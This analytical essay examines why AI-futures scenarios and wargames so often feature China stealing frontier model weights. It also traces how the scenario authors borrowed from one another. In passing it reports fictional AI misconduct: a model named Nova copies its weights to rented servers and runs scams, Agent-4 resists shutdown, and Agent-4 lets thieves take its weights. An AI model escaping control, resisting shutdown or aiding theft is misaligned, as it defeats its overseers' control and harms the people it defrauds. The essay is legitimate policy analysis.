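AI research can speed up for months without forcing a government to act on any particular day. A detected theft gives a president a culprit, a loss and an immediate decision to make. This would explain why most of the successful thefts in these stories are discovered quickly, although the specialists Dean polled gave slightly less than even odds that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month.

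Yet many other events can prompt a government to intervene. RAND's exercises use an intelligence report, a company's announcement, a virus and a criminal campaign as triggers. In the later AI Futures scenario, the theft of Agent-2 leads only to more security staff and stricter contracts. After an AI's faulty software update kills four hospital patients, Congress orders companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In "Arms race", the American government forms a secret partnership with the three leading laboratories months before China steals anything.

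The need for a dramatic event therefore explains why the stories contain a shock, but not why the shock is so often a theft. Theft adds a foreign enemy. In "Diplomacy", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI model named Nova copies its own weights to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from online scams. As in "Arms race", a company loses control of a copy of its model. But no state is to blame, and within months governments hold a summit in Washington and agree to fund safety research jointly. The American and Chinese presidents also get a hotline. In "Arms race", the loss leads to sabotage because China caused it.

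### The authors know and borrow from one another

The later AI Futures scenario is openly a variation on *AI 2027*. Its author, Steven, mainly changed the number of strong American companies and how Agent-4 reacts when people try to shut it down. The theft of Agent-2 was not one of the main changes, so its reappearance is not new evidence that a theft is likely. Steven also says that he took the idea for the treaty at the end from *AI 2027*, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, were heavily involved in choosing what happens.

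The links extend to other organisations. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Cass-Beggs and da Mota of CIGI and Jeff Alstott of RAND, though the think tank says their help doesn't imply endorsement. Daan Juijn, one of the think tank's authors, gave feedback on the later AI Futures scenario, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and the think tank's scenarios.

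"Arms race" shares many details with *AI 2027*. In both, China delays the theft because it expects only one chance, uses people inside the company, and struggles to run the stolen model efficiently. Both have China gather its researchers beside a large power station, nuclear in one case and hydroelectric in the other. In both, 200 people know an American secret. In *AI 2027* they are OpenBrain employees who know what Agent-2 can do, and in "Arms race" they are employees and officials who know about the secret partnership. Two groups working separately might both have China steal a model, but they would be unlikely to share so many other details.

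This affects how far the three stories should raise a reader's estimate that a state will steal a frontier model. Suppose the estimate starts at 20% and each independent scenario containing a theft doubles the odds. Three independent scenarios would raise the estimate to 67%, but one would raise it only to 33%. *AI 2027*, "Arms race" and the later AI Futures scenario are closer to one source than to three. Even doubling the odds is generous, because an author can write about a theft without thinking it more likely than not.

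Intelligence Rising is more independent. Its designers produced the first structured version in 2019, and the last of the 43 games took place nine months before *AI 2027* appeared. Still, the people involved have overlapping interests and backgrounds. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement work on AI risks. Borrowing therefore explains much of the similarity between the written scenarios, but the idea of stealing a leading model is older than any of them.

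The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* are not independent evidence either, because the same team designs the games and writes the scenarios. Each can make the other seem more plausible without any new outside evidence. Kokotajlo commented that the rapid upheavals in the later scenario felt too fast to him, but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the games his team runs.

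### The story helps the case for better security

A vivid account of a stolen model could persuade a government to spend more on protecting future models. Some people who warn about theft would benefit from that spending. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, has authors who sell security testing. Intelligence Rising's facilitators do not sell such a product, but they also want laboratories to take security more seriously.

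The scenarios were probably not written mainly to sell better security, because they show defences failing or being bypassed. In *AI 2027*, new security requirements come too late to protect Agent-2, and government security staff at OpenBrain fail to prevent the theft of Agent-4 because the model itself lets the thieves in. In "Licensed utopia", the company's defences protect the weights, but someone has blackmailed two researchers into giving up important secrets.

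The wish for more security spending may help to explain why people repeat the weight-theft story, but there is little evidence that it explains why authors wrote it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list six additional recommendations from the CIGI workshop, such as arms control and a ban on AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, and none is mainly about guarding weights. People can also argue for more security without a theft scenario, as Shenk and colleagues do when they propose stronger counterintelligence after exercises about a virus.

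### What the emphasis on theft hides

A rival can catch up without any single event that a scenario's author could date. Suppose China is six months behind and advances at half the American pace. After a year it is 12 months behind. If a steady leak of secrets raises its pace to three quarters, it is only nine months behind. The American lead is then three months shorter than it would have been without the leak, but it has still grown and no alarm has gone off, so officials may think their security is working. In one ending of "Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, competitors hire researchers from FrontierAI and learn the secrets of its latest breakthrough. Four months later another American company has an equally good model, and policymakers have largely missed the significance of the first one.

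Capabilities can also spread when a developer publishes a model. In the European exercises, officials first had to deal with criminals who misused a model called FlowGPT. The officials had some influence over the model because the government supported its developer. They lost that influence in the second half, when another developer published an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. A government that prepared only for theft would have no plan for such a release, which would make the model available to every rival at once.

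None of the written scenarios with a theft has a government blame the wrong state or retaliate for a theft that never happened. In the later AI Futures scenario, American officials see China's sudden improvement and don't realise that it stole Agent-4. Officials who had read a few of these scenarios might instead assume that any sudden Chinese advance resulted from theft.

An AI that copies itself would make this mistake more likely. If Nova had sent its weights to rented servers in Asia during a crisis over Taiwan, FrontierAI's engineers would have seen a large, unexplained transfer to a foreign address, and many officials would have suspected Chinese hackers first. In the story, researchers at a nonprofit identify Nova by recognising its writing style in several scams, but a president under pressure might not wait for that kind of evidence.

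Because the scenarios nearly always cast China as the thief, they give American readers practice in deciding how to punish a theft but very little in deciding whether to commit one. Cyber Surprise suggests that the second decision would be just as pressing for them if China took the lead. A government that had ordered its agencies to acquire a Chinese model would also find it harder to argue that stealing weights justifies an attack.

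Exercises could test for false accusations fairly cheaply. RAND could give 20 groups of players the same reports of a sudden Chinese advance and an odd transfer of data from an American laboratory. The facilitators would decide beforehand that China had stolen the model in ten of the games, and that in the other ten it had caught up by distillation and the transfer was a harmless backup. Players could ask for more evidence, but each request would use up time. The results would show how often informed people order retaliation before asking the questions that could tell the two cases apart, though not how a real president would behave.
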